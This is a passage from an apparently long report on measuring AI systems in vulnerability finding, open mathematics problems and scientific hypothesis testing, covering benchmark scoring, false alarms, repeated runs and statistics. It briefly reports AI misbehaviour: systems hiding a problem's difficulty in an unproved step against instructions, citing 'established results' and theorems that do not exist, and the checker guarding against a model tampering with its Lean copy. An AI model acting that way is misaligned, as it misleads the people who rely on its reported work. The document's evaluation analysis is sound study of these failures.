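|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.9999 | 18.0 |
| Less careful | 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.94 | 22.5 |
| Submits everything | 12 | 228 | 5% | 0.19 | 4.5 |

The team that submits everything has more hits than the careful team but a quarter of its score. The less careful team outscores both. The careful team would gain from one more correct submission even if it came with 11 more wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organizers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging experiments. This scoring is reasonable in a competition where a computer checks most submissions, but it would be too lenient for maintainers who have to read them all.

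The penalty still decided second place. Theori, a security company, had about 227 points before penalties and lost 16.3. Trail of Bits (2025), a rival whose system was more than 90% accurate, had 220 and lost 0.6, so it finished ahead and won $1.5 million more in prize money. Theori's system sometimes submitted repairs without an input to demonstrate the bug, which may explain part of its penalty. The team with the second-largest penalty did the same.

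### Benchmarks that publish false alarms

Many well-known security benchmarks count only successes. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe several of them. In CyberGym, a system must produce an input that triggers a known bug in the old version of a program but not in the fixed one. CVE-Bench counts successful attacks on test websites, and Cybench uses planted hacking challenges. These checks make the hits trustworthy, but unless the rules limit its attempts, a system can fail any number of times before each hit without lowering its score. A system that finds a real bug other than the known one may get no credit.

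Some of the tests published in 2026 count false alarms too. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of 24 combinations of models and agent software twice on one live program. A review process based partly on AI models and partly on demonstrating the bugs confirmed 265 different vulnerabilities. Their false-report rate is the share of a system's reports that reviewers rejected or could not confirm. The table gives the average of two runs for six of the models.

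| Model | Confirmed vulnerabilities per run | False-report rate | Scanning cost per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest false-report rate of the 24 models, but it found fewer than half as many vulnerabilities as GLM-5.3. Per run, GLM-5.3 found 26 more real vulnerabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol and made about 15 more false reports. Most maintainers would probably accept that trade-off.

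These rates are fairly low because each model first reviewed its own reports and discarded those it no longer judged to be true. Reviewers later judged 680 of the 1,232 discarded reports to be true, although many described a bug that the same run had already reported. Excluding such duplicates, the models discarded 455 real bugs and kept 3,979. Publishing only the reports that pass such a filter therefore hides some lost recall as well as many false alarms.

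*The History Is the Detector* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the size of the answer key. It compares several AI bug-finding tools on an old version of wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. The first answer key had nine bugs, and Anthropic's open-source tool found none. When the researchers expanded the key to 64 bugs that wolfSSL's developers had since disclosed, the same tool found 15. OpenAI's tool found 22 with 52 reports, and the researchers' own system, BugStone-E2E, found 33 with 103.

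If every unmatched report were false, precision would be about 42% for OpenAI's tool and 32% for BugStone-E2E. Both figures are probably too low, since some unmatched reports may describe real bugs that nobody has disclosed. BugStone-E2E's recall may be too high. Its rules are derived from vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2026, a period that overlaps with the disclosure of the test bugs, so some rules could have come from the test bugs themselves.

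The two-part study by Li and colleagues found worse results on live projects. Of 6,442 warnings sampled from AI-based and traditional tools, 5,896 (92%) were false. The tools varied widely, and the lowest false discovery rates were 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. The pooled 92% is a poor estimate for any particular tool, but it shows why high recall on known bugs is not enough to make a tool useful.

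### Scanning the same code again

Measuring how consistently a system reports the same findings doesn't require a list of known bugs. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* reports that a scanner built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced only 17% of its findings across three runs on the same code, or 6 of about 35 distinct findings. But each run produced 45 to 47 findings, which is hard to reconcile with that total. Contrast Security also sells a competing way of finding vulnerabilities, so the 17% figure needs independent confirmation.

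*The History Is the Detector* reports ten runs of BugStone-E2E on an old version of Pillow, an image library, using the same model and the same 8,115 suspicious pieces of code. Each run flagged between 125 and 147 of them as bugs. The ten runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

On average, two of these runs shared about 61% of their combined findings, but only 23% of the findings appeared in all ten runs. A reproducibility figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs. Galea Curmi and Wilde made the same two-run comparison using only confirmed vulnerabilities and found that the overlap ranged from 35% to 83%, depending on the model. Contrast Security was evidently right that scans vary a great deal, but these results don't support treating its 17% figure as typical.

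Findings that recur are more likely to be true. In the Snyk test, 134 of the 158 findings that matched the answer key appeared in all five runs, compared with 22 of the 161 that didn't match. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A finding only had to name the right type of vulnerability to match the key, while unmatched findings counted as recurring only if they also pointed to the same line. A finding that recurs can still be false. In one program, the code looked vulnerable, so all 25 model runs reported a database vulnerability in a function that never contacts a database. The function only records the query and returns an empty list.

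### Estimating how many bugs remain

The overlap between two scans can also be used to estimate how many bugs both have missed. Suppose one scan finds 40 real bugs and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second scan found 12 of the first scan's 40 bugs, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the bugs in the program, its 30 bugs imply a total of 100. The formula is

estimated total = (bugs in first scan × bugs in second scan) / bugs in both

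Together, the two scans found 58 different bugs, so about 42 remain. Ecologists call this method *capture-recapture*. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later count how many animals in a second catch have marks.

The method assumes that finding a bug in one scan makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. AI scans break this assumption because they tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones. If the program also contained 50 bugs that neither scan could detect, the counts of 40, 30 and 12 would not change, so the estimate would still be 100 even though the true total was 150.

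The Pillow scans show a similar effect. An average run had 134 findings and a second run added 32, so about 102 were common to both. The formula estimates a total of about 176 from these figures, but ten runs produced 243. Some findings appeared in nearly every run and others only rarely, which made the overlap between any two runs misleadingly large.

False reports can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose that ten of the 40 reports in the first scan and ten of the 30 in the second were false, and that none of these appeared in both. Removing them would leave 30 and 20 reports, still with 12 in common, and would lower the estimated total from 100 to 50. Someone therefore has to check the reports before using them to estimate how many bugs are left.

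With more than two scans, statisticians can estimate how many findings have never appeared from the number that appeared in only one or two of them. One such method, Chao2, gave an estimate of about 302 possible findings for Pillow. *The History Is the Detector* warns that this is the number of places the system might eventually report, not the number of vulnerabilities in the library. The researchers hadn't confirmed the findings by running the code, so some were probably false.

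Pillow also had 21 real vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed and fixed. The system passed the code for only five of these to the language model. Ten runs together found four of the five, while a typical single run found one. More runs could not have found the other 16, because earlier stages of the system had no rule for them or had filtered them out.

Using a different model doesn't necessarily make the scans independent. On the same Pillow code, one run of the small model GPT-5 mini included 78% of what the much more expensive GPT-5.5 reported, about the same as the overlap between two runs of GPT-5 mini. A wider mix of systems helps more. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, the best system found 60% of the 265 confirmed vulnerabilities in two runs, and 14% of them were found by only one model. But in the wolfSSL comparison, every tool missed the same 21 of the 64 known bugs,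 including four in files that none of the tools could read.

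## Fixed lists of unsolved mathematical problems

Tests on known bugs depend on an answer key, which can omit real bugs or leak into a model's training data. A mathematics test can do without a key because Lean can check new proofs. The test can therefore consist of unsolved problems.

AI systems had solved several open problems by the summer of 2026, but developers announced their successes and not their failures, as Tao complained in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). A fixed list prevents this selective reporting. The evaluator chooses the problems before any system attempts them, gives every system the same budget, and publishes the outcome for every problem, so readers can calculate each system's success rate.

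### FrontierMath Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and Bloom had criticized people who used the whole site to measure AI progress. Many of the problems that AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only a small change to a known method.

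*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), a benchmark that Epoch AI released in September 2026, contains 68 conjectures that Bloom picked because he considered them especially difficult and interesting. He required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He acknowledges that the choice is subjective, and it favors his own interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so one new idea might solve several of them.

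Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and a model can resolve it by proving either the statement or its negation. Every model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

The checker is Comparator, the Lean tool described earlier, which rejects altered statements and definitions, extra axioms and placeholders such as `sorry`. The model and Comparator run in separate isolated environments, and only the text of the proof passes between them, so the model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Comparator also runs the whole proof through a clean copy of the kernel, in case the model found a way around the kernel the first time.

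Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement expresses what Erdős meant. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, a library that Google DeepMind maintains, had already written 50 of the 68 statements. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI was still seeking further expert review when it released the benchmark.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none. One of the two, problem 126, concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two different members of a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Turán had shown that this count grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. The model also disproved problem 74, which concerns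 graphs that are close to being two-colorable.

The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. But at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, the expected cost per resolution, including failed attempts, is roughly $10,000.

In calculating that figure, Adamczewski and Bloom excluded a third resolution, a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405, because attempts should have stopped at $300. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices, so Epoch AI's software charged it about half the true rate and let attempts continue to about $550. Counting the disproof and using the full cost of all 68 attempts, which must have been roughly $37,000, would give about $12,000 per resolution, so the correction makes little difference to the cost.

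### How little two successes establish

With 2 successes in 68 attempts, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 1% to 10%. If Bloom had picked another 68 conjectures of the same kind, zero or five successes would not have been very surprising.

The lead over any one of the other models is also weak evidence. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 were equally good and two successes fell at random among their 136 attempts, both successes would go to the same model about half the time, which is why Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.5. Among five equally good models, both successes would go to a single model about 20% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero on such a list about one time in eight.

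### Repeating the attempts

Epoch AI reran GPT-6 Astra on the same conjectures, often with larger budgets and different settings. The counts below include the original run.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
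| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | |

These results are much better evidence of competence than the original two successes, though Adamczewski and Bloom don't treat them as a benchmark score because the conditions varied and some conjectures got more attempts than others. The model succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or 7%. If every attempt had that chance of success, the probability of six successes in a row on one problem would be less than one in a million. The model's ability is therefore concentrated on particular problems, like the specialist's in the earlier comparison of benchmark measures.

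Every success on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every success on the other three cost more. If Epoch AI repeated its test at the $300 budget, GPT-6 Astra would probably score 2 of 68 again. The interval of 1% to 10% is still right for estimating how well the model would do on new conjectures of this kind.

The repeated attempts also strengthen the comparison with the other models. Problems 74 and 126 stand out only because GPT-6 Astra solved them in the original run, so a fair comparison excludes those two successes. GPT-6 Astra's eight further attempts all succeeded, while the other four models made eight attempts in total and all failed. If the eight successes were distributed at random among these 16 attempts, GPT-6 Astra would get all of them only about once in 12,900 times. The settings were not identical, but that seems unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

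Repeated success is stronger evidence of competence when the proofs differ. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The three arguments for problem 126 prove different lower bounds on the number of primes, which grow as n to the power 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2. A model that had found one trick by luck, or memorized one text, would be more likely to produce the same proof each time. The two disproofs of problem 1, however, appear to be essentially the same.

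### Why one success in three is not a guess

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a well-known 1962 question about how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree of a given size. GPT-6 Astra proved it in one of three attempts, so its success rate on the problem is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 91%.

One in three is also probably too high an estimate, since problems 548 and 571 attract attention only because the model solved them. The model made 178 attempts on these two problems and the 56 unresolved conjectures, and it succeeded twice, which is about what we would expect if it had a 1% chance per attempt on all 58. The 56 can't all be problems that the model solves a third of the time, because its 172 attempts on them would then have produced about 57 successes.

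Even a 1% success rate would be far above chance. Comparator accepts only a complete proof, which randomly generated text would practically never produce, whereas a guess about whether a conjecture is true would be right about half the time. The model also could not have copied the proof, since none was known.

A hit can still be lucky in the sense that the next attempt would probably fail. This kind of luck matters to someone deciding how many attempts to pay for. If the true success rate is one in three, seven more attempts would have a 94% chance of producing another proof. If it is 1%, they would have a 7% chance. In both cases the proof required competence that the model can't apply reliably. A low success rate is also weak evidence about the worth of the result. Bloom calls the proof of 548 "surprisingly short and elegant", and it settles the full conjecture.

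The five resolutions took more than $220,000 of computing, or over $44,000 each. The 14 successful attempts account for only about $4,600 of this, so a report that mentioned only those would have made the discoveries seem far cheaper than they were.

### Seventeen solved by the end of October

A list of open problems goes out of date as people and AI systems solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in a mass release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The 17 include solutions found by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so this 25% is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%. It does show that the original score was far from the limit of what AI could do with these conjectures.

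Published proofs will eventually enter training data. Every model Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the conjectures were solved. For later models, Epoch AI plans to drop the conjectures solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This prevents memorization, but it also removes the conjectures that turned out to be easiest. On the 51 still open at the end of October, GPT-6 Astra's official score would be zero.

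### A search through 353 statements

An evaluator can avoid subjective selection by testing a system on every available problem. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures library. AlphaProof Nexus combines the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof, a specialized theorem prover, and uses Lean's error messages to revise its proofs. The researchers stopped each search after 3,000 rounds if it had not found a proof. The system resolved nine statements, or 2.5%.

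That rate is close to GPT-6 Astra's 2.9%, but the two lists differ greatly in difficulty. The 353 statements included weaker variants and separate parts of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

The search exposed an ambiguity in problems 125 and 741. Both ask about the density of a set, roughly the share of the whole numbers it contains, but density has several technical definitions. The system first solved both problems under one definition, then solved them again after the wording was corrected to a more suitable one. One reading of problem 741 remains open. Lean accepted all of these proofs, so only people familiar with the problems could notice that some had answered the wrong question.

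Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem and acknowledge that this leaves out the search through all 353 statements. If each of the 344 failures had cost only $100, they would add about $3,800 to the cost per success. *h1* (2026), which describes a later theorem prover, handles this better: it compares the two systems on six of the same statements and reports average spending over all groups of attempts as well as over the successful ones. On problem 125, every attempt by the later prover ran into time limits in Lean, so the prover has no cost per success for that problem.

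After the search, the team tested simpler versions of the system on the nine solved statements. The most basic version, a language model that alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved all nine when given 100 attempts at each. This suggests that the system's extra components were often unnecessary, although they saved money on the two problems where they helped most. Nobody ran the basic version on the other 344 statements, so the test doesn't show how many of the 353 it would have solved. With one attempt at each, it might have solved fewer than nine, or solved some that the full system missed.

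In a sample of unsuccessful attempts, the system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other attempts, it relied on "established results" that did not exist. Lean rejected these attempts automatically, but without it a human reader would have had to find the gap.

### First Proof

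First Proof, a series of tests, relies on human readers. Its questions are research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so no answers are available online. Each problem is known to have a fairly short solution, which makes a failure easier to interpret than on an open problem, which may be out of anyone's reach.

In the informal first round, in February 2026, teams ran their own systems and announced their own results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) disclosed that the company's staff had suggested strategies for the model to retry and, for some problems, had chosen the best of several attempts. The company thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It initially thought the same of a sixth, on problem 2, until outside experts found otherwise.

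For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) ran all the systems themselves. Four systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. They produced 39 submissions, and server errors prevented the fortieth. Thirty expert referees graded the anonymous submissions, with two or three referees for each. A submission passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. These could include fixing a mathematical gap if the referee was confident that an expert could do it without another review.

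The most widely quoted result is that seven of the ten problems received a passing solution. But this combines all four systems, and no single system passed on seven:

| System | Submissions that passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

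Of the 39 submissions, 17 (44%) passed. The UCLA system, built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed on the same five problems as that model did alone but cost 41 times as much. Momus had technical faults during the run, so its score probably understates what it can do.

First Proof also documents how models fail, because its referees read every submission. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem. On another problem, it cited a real result but claimed that the result holds everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error. FrontierMath Erdős gives no comparable information about false claims. A model that submits ten flawed proofs before a correct one scores the same as a model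 that submits only the correct one.

Unpublished problems can still resemble published ones. Richard Schwartz adapted one problem from his recent proof about paper Möbius bands, changing it so that no result in his paper could be used directly. Three systems solved it by translating his earlier argument, and two of them reused his labels without citing the paper. Translating the argument takes some skill, but much less than finding it, which Schwartz had worked on intermittently for about four years.

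The selection of problems also affects the scores. Before the test, the organizers gave candidate problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. This makes the list harder, but a pass rate on it is weak evidence of how often AI can solve the problems that come up in ordinary research.

For the third round, in October 2026, the organizers introduced negative scores for incorrect solutions, while blank answers and those acknowledged to be partial scored zero. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. With only ten problems, the difference between nine and seven could easily be chance. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, an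 Anthropic system, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. MerLean, an academic system, solved four of the ten. Unlike a count of solved problems, negative scoring gives systems like Siege credit for recognizing when they don't have a proof.

Three of the five systems could search the web in that round. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

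### Difficulty and the choice of checker

A solve rate can depend more on the difficulty of the list than on the choice of model, so it means very little unless the list is named. GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the problems in First Proof's third round, while its pre-release version solved 3% of those in FrontierMath Erdős. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, also stated in Lean but of uncertain mathematical importance. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of them with $50 per conjecture, but none of Bloom's 68 problems with $300 per problem. Claude Fable 5, which also resolved none of Bloom's problems, resolved 44% of a 100-conjecture subset of *OEIS Open* with $200 per conjecture.

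Requiring a proof in Lean makes a hard problem harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized. A model that found such a proof within a $300 budget would probably still score zero. FrontierMath Erdős therefore measures finding and formalizing a proof together, and may considerably underestimate a model's ability to find one. First Proof does not require Lean, but its organizers have to recruit experts again for every new system they test.

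The solution to some open problems is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with an unusual property, so a program can grade it without Lean or referees. HorizonMath, with 101 problems, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 50, use problems of this kind. Adamczewski and Bloom list several drawbacks. Most of mathematics consists of general statements that no single object can prove. A problem also has no solution in the required form if the object doesn't exist, which Epoch AI estimates is true of 10% to 40% of its problems.

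The checks can also be inconclusive. HorizonMath accepts some formulas because they match a known number to many digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof. It also relies on a language model to reject answers that simply contain the number. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs might not have accepted a correct solution.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) has four language models independently compare each solution with the exact problem statement and label it solved, partial or unsolved. These judges can assess general statements without formalization and give credit for partial progress, which neither Comparator nor a checking program can do. But the experiments with AI judges on competition problems showed that several models can accept the same wrong answer, so four favorable verdicts on an open problem are much weaker evidence than one proof accepted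 by Comparator.

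## Scientific hypotheses put to new tests

Lean can check a proof, and a crash usually confirms a memory bug, but hypotheses about cells or patients have no comparable check. An experiment takes weeks, and its result is noisy enough that a different sample or analyst may reverse it. Laboratories therefore test only a few of the hypotheses an AI system proposes, and people usually choose which ones. If three of five tested drugs work, that result depends on the system's list, the judgment of the people who chose from it, and how easy the test was to pass.

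### The enrichment factor

Drug researchers measure how much a method of choosing candidates improves on a simpler method with the *enrichment factor*:

enrichment factor = hit rate among the system's choices / hit rate among random or standard choices

Suppose a library contains 2,000 drugs, of which 40 (2%) would slow the growth of a certain cancer cell. An AI system picks 50 drugs from the library, and six work. Its hit rate is 12%, so its enrichment factor over random choice is 6. If pharmacologists working without the system would have had a hit rate of 10%, the system's enrichment factor over standard practice is only 1.2.

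The enrichment factor over random choice is precision divided by the base rate. Its maximum is 1 divided by the base rate, so it can reach 50 in this library but only 2 in a pool where half the drugs work. Factors from pools with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the 2% hit rate in advance. If the laboratory also tested 50 randomly chosen drugs, it would expect one hit but have a 36% chance of finding none. The enrichment factor would then be undefined. When hits are rare, the comparison group has to be larger than the group of AI choices, so a laboratory with a small budget leaves it out first.

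### Kosmos and its 102 statements

Auditing a system's written claims takes less work than new experiments. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a system from the company Edison Scientific that receives a dataset and a research goal. For up to 12 hours it alternates between analyzing the data and reading papers, and then it writes three or four reports. The developers took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Scientists tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers on which Kosmos had based it. The published percentages imply these counts:

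| Type of statement | Checked | Held up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Of the three, the interpretations are closest to scientific hypotheses, and they did worst. With only 19 of them, the true share could be from about 35% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

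The overall accuracy rate of 79.4% is little help in estimating how many of Kosmos's discoveries are true. Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims, so at that rate about five would be wrong, and the conclusion might depend on any of them. Many of the correct statements are also routine descriptions of the data that any competent analyst would get right.

One of the seven discoveries that the paper highlights includes a weak result in a long argument. Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant protects against type 2 diabetes by changing how certain proteins control nearby genes. It had a list of 12 such proteins, searched several databases for links between them and five genes, and found one link with a p-value of 0.042. Twelve independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one significant result by chance 46% of the time. Kosmos's developers later found support for parts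 of the proposal in other data, which is better evidence than the p-value.

### Three hypotheses against random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested Kosmos from outside the company. They took three of its hypotheses about radiation biology, repeated the analyses, and asked how often randomly chosen genes would do as well as the genes that Kosmos had named. The second hypothesis named two genes, and the researchers scored the third in two ways:

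| Claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells activate the p53 damage response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
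| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |
| The same score, by hazard ratio | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat judged the first hypothesis false, the OGT claim unsupported, the CDO1 claim well supported, and the 12-gene score plausible but uncertain.

The first hypothesis, too, would be more fairly called "unsupported". Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in 12. No result from these four lines could have met the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

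The comparison with random scores mattered most for the 12-gene score. Its hazard ratio for recurrence had a p-value of 0.007 in an ordinary test, but more than a third of random 12-gene scores had hazard ratios at least as far from 1. Many genes vary with how fast a tumor's cells divide, which affects the outcome, so a random set will often predict recurrence to some degree. The ordinary test compares the score with no information, whereas comparing it with random scores tests whether these particular 12 genes matter.

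The score did better on concordance, the chance that a score correctly ranks two patients by how soon their cancer returns. Only 1.7% of random scores matched its value of 0.613. The two measures can disagree because a hazard ratio describes the effect of one unit of the score, so it depends on how widely the score varies between patients. Concordance depends only on the ranking, which probably makes it the better guide here. A concordance of 0.613 is still only modest predictive power, since guessing would give 0.5.

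The verdict on CDO1 seems too generous. If 0.39% of random genes do as well as CDO1, about 78 genes in a set of 20,000 would, and a system that searched the whole set would be sure to find some. The comparison therefore needs to correct for the number of genes searched, for example by controlling the false discovery rate. Nusrat and Nusrat also acknowledge that they used the same data as Kosmos. CDO1 is a good candidate for a test on new cell lines, which would avoid both problems.

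### How Popper limits false acceptance

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Popper, a system that tests a hypothesis in steps and limits in advance how often it will accept a false one. An audit after the fact, by contrast, has to reconstruct what a system tried.

Popper starts with a broad claim, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune signaling protein. A language model proposes a measurable effect that should be absent if the claim is false. The model is given the names of the available data tables and their columns but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on its result. A separate check discards tests with too little bearing on the claim. Another agent then writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.

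Popper converts each p-value p into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that it can multiply across tests:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The published example is consistent with κ = 0.5, which makes the e-value 0.5/√p. Popper multiplies the e-values as they arrive and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated rate of false acceptance. At α = 10%, the product must reach 10.

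| Round | What Popper tested | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the ZAP70 protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Whether variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the pathway's activity | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Whether rare ZAP70 variants accompany immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

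The third test produced no p-value, and the published total can be reproduced only if Popper treated the result as a p-value of 1. Failed and unfavorable tests therefore lower the product instead of being left out.

If the hypothesis is false and the p-values are valid, each e-value averages at most 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The product of the e-values then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt. He has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching $10, even if he can quit whenever he likes. Popper can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 10 without exceeding its 10% limit on false acceptance. Fisher's method, a traditional way to combine p-values, doesn't guarantee this limit when testing can stop early. When the researchers used it in place of e-values, it accepted 17% to 31% of the false hypotheses.

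The researchers measured Popper's errors on three sets of hypotheses whose answers they knew or could approximate. DiscoveryBench supplied 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields. The other two sets concern genes that regulate two immune proteins, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship between them.

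| Test set | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted (power) |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

The paper reports that the error stayed below 10% on every set, but on DiscoveryBench it was slightly above 10%, by less than the variation between runs. Nine human experts who worked on the interleukin-2 hypotheses had similar error and power but took almost ten times as long.

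The mathematical guarantee holds only if every test is relevant. Without the relevance check, the error rate on the interleukin-2 set rose to 34%. When Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the error rate was 78% even with the check. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure.

Shuffled data are also an easier test than real false hypotheses. Two genes can be active in the same tissues because both are useful to immune cells, even if neither regulates the other. The second ZAP70 test would then give a small p-value although the claim was false. Shuffling removes such indirect connections along with the causal ones, so Popper's error on real biological claims is probably higher than in the table.

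If one in 20 of the tested hypotheses were true, only 27% of those accepted at the interleukin-2 rates would be true. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to later work.

The base rate of true hypotheses depends on what a system looks for. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoDiscovery, a system that searches for results that surprise a language model, and tests it on 21 datasets. The system asks the model repeatedly whether a hypothesis is true, shows it the outcome of an analysis, and asks again. A result counts as surprising if the model's average belief crosses 50%. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses, experts also found about two-thirds of the surprising results surprising. This search helps find results worth a scientist's attention, but if the model's doubts are at all reliable, claims it considered unlikely start from a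 lower base rate and need stronger confirmation.

### Drugs from Co-Scientist and Robin

New laboratory experiments avoid testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. Nature Asia reported in May 2026 that *Nature* had published papers describing such experiments for two AI systems, Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from the research organization FutureHouse. Both teams kept scientists involved throughout.

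Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, ranks them by having language models compare them in a tournament, and revises the better ones. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used the system to search 2,300 approved drugs for new cancer treatments. For acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, oncologists chose five of 30 top-ranked candidates, favoring drugs that act on several processes involved in the disease. In a second test, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. A third test concerned liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver.

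| Test | Candidates | Chosen by | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukemia | 30 top-ranked | Oncologists | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, leukemia, no earlier evidence | A ranked list | Experts | 3 | 1 |
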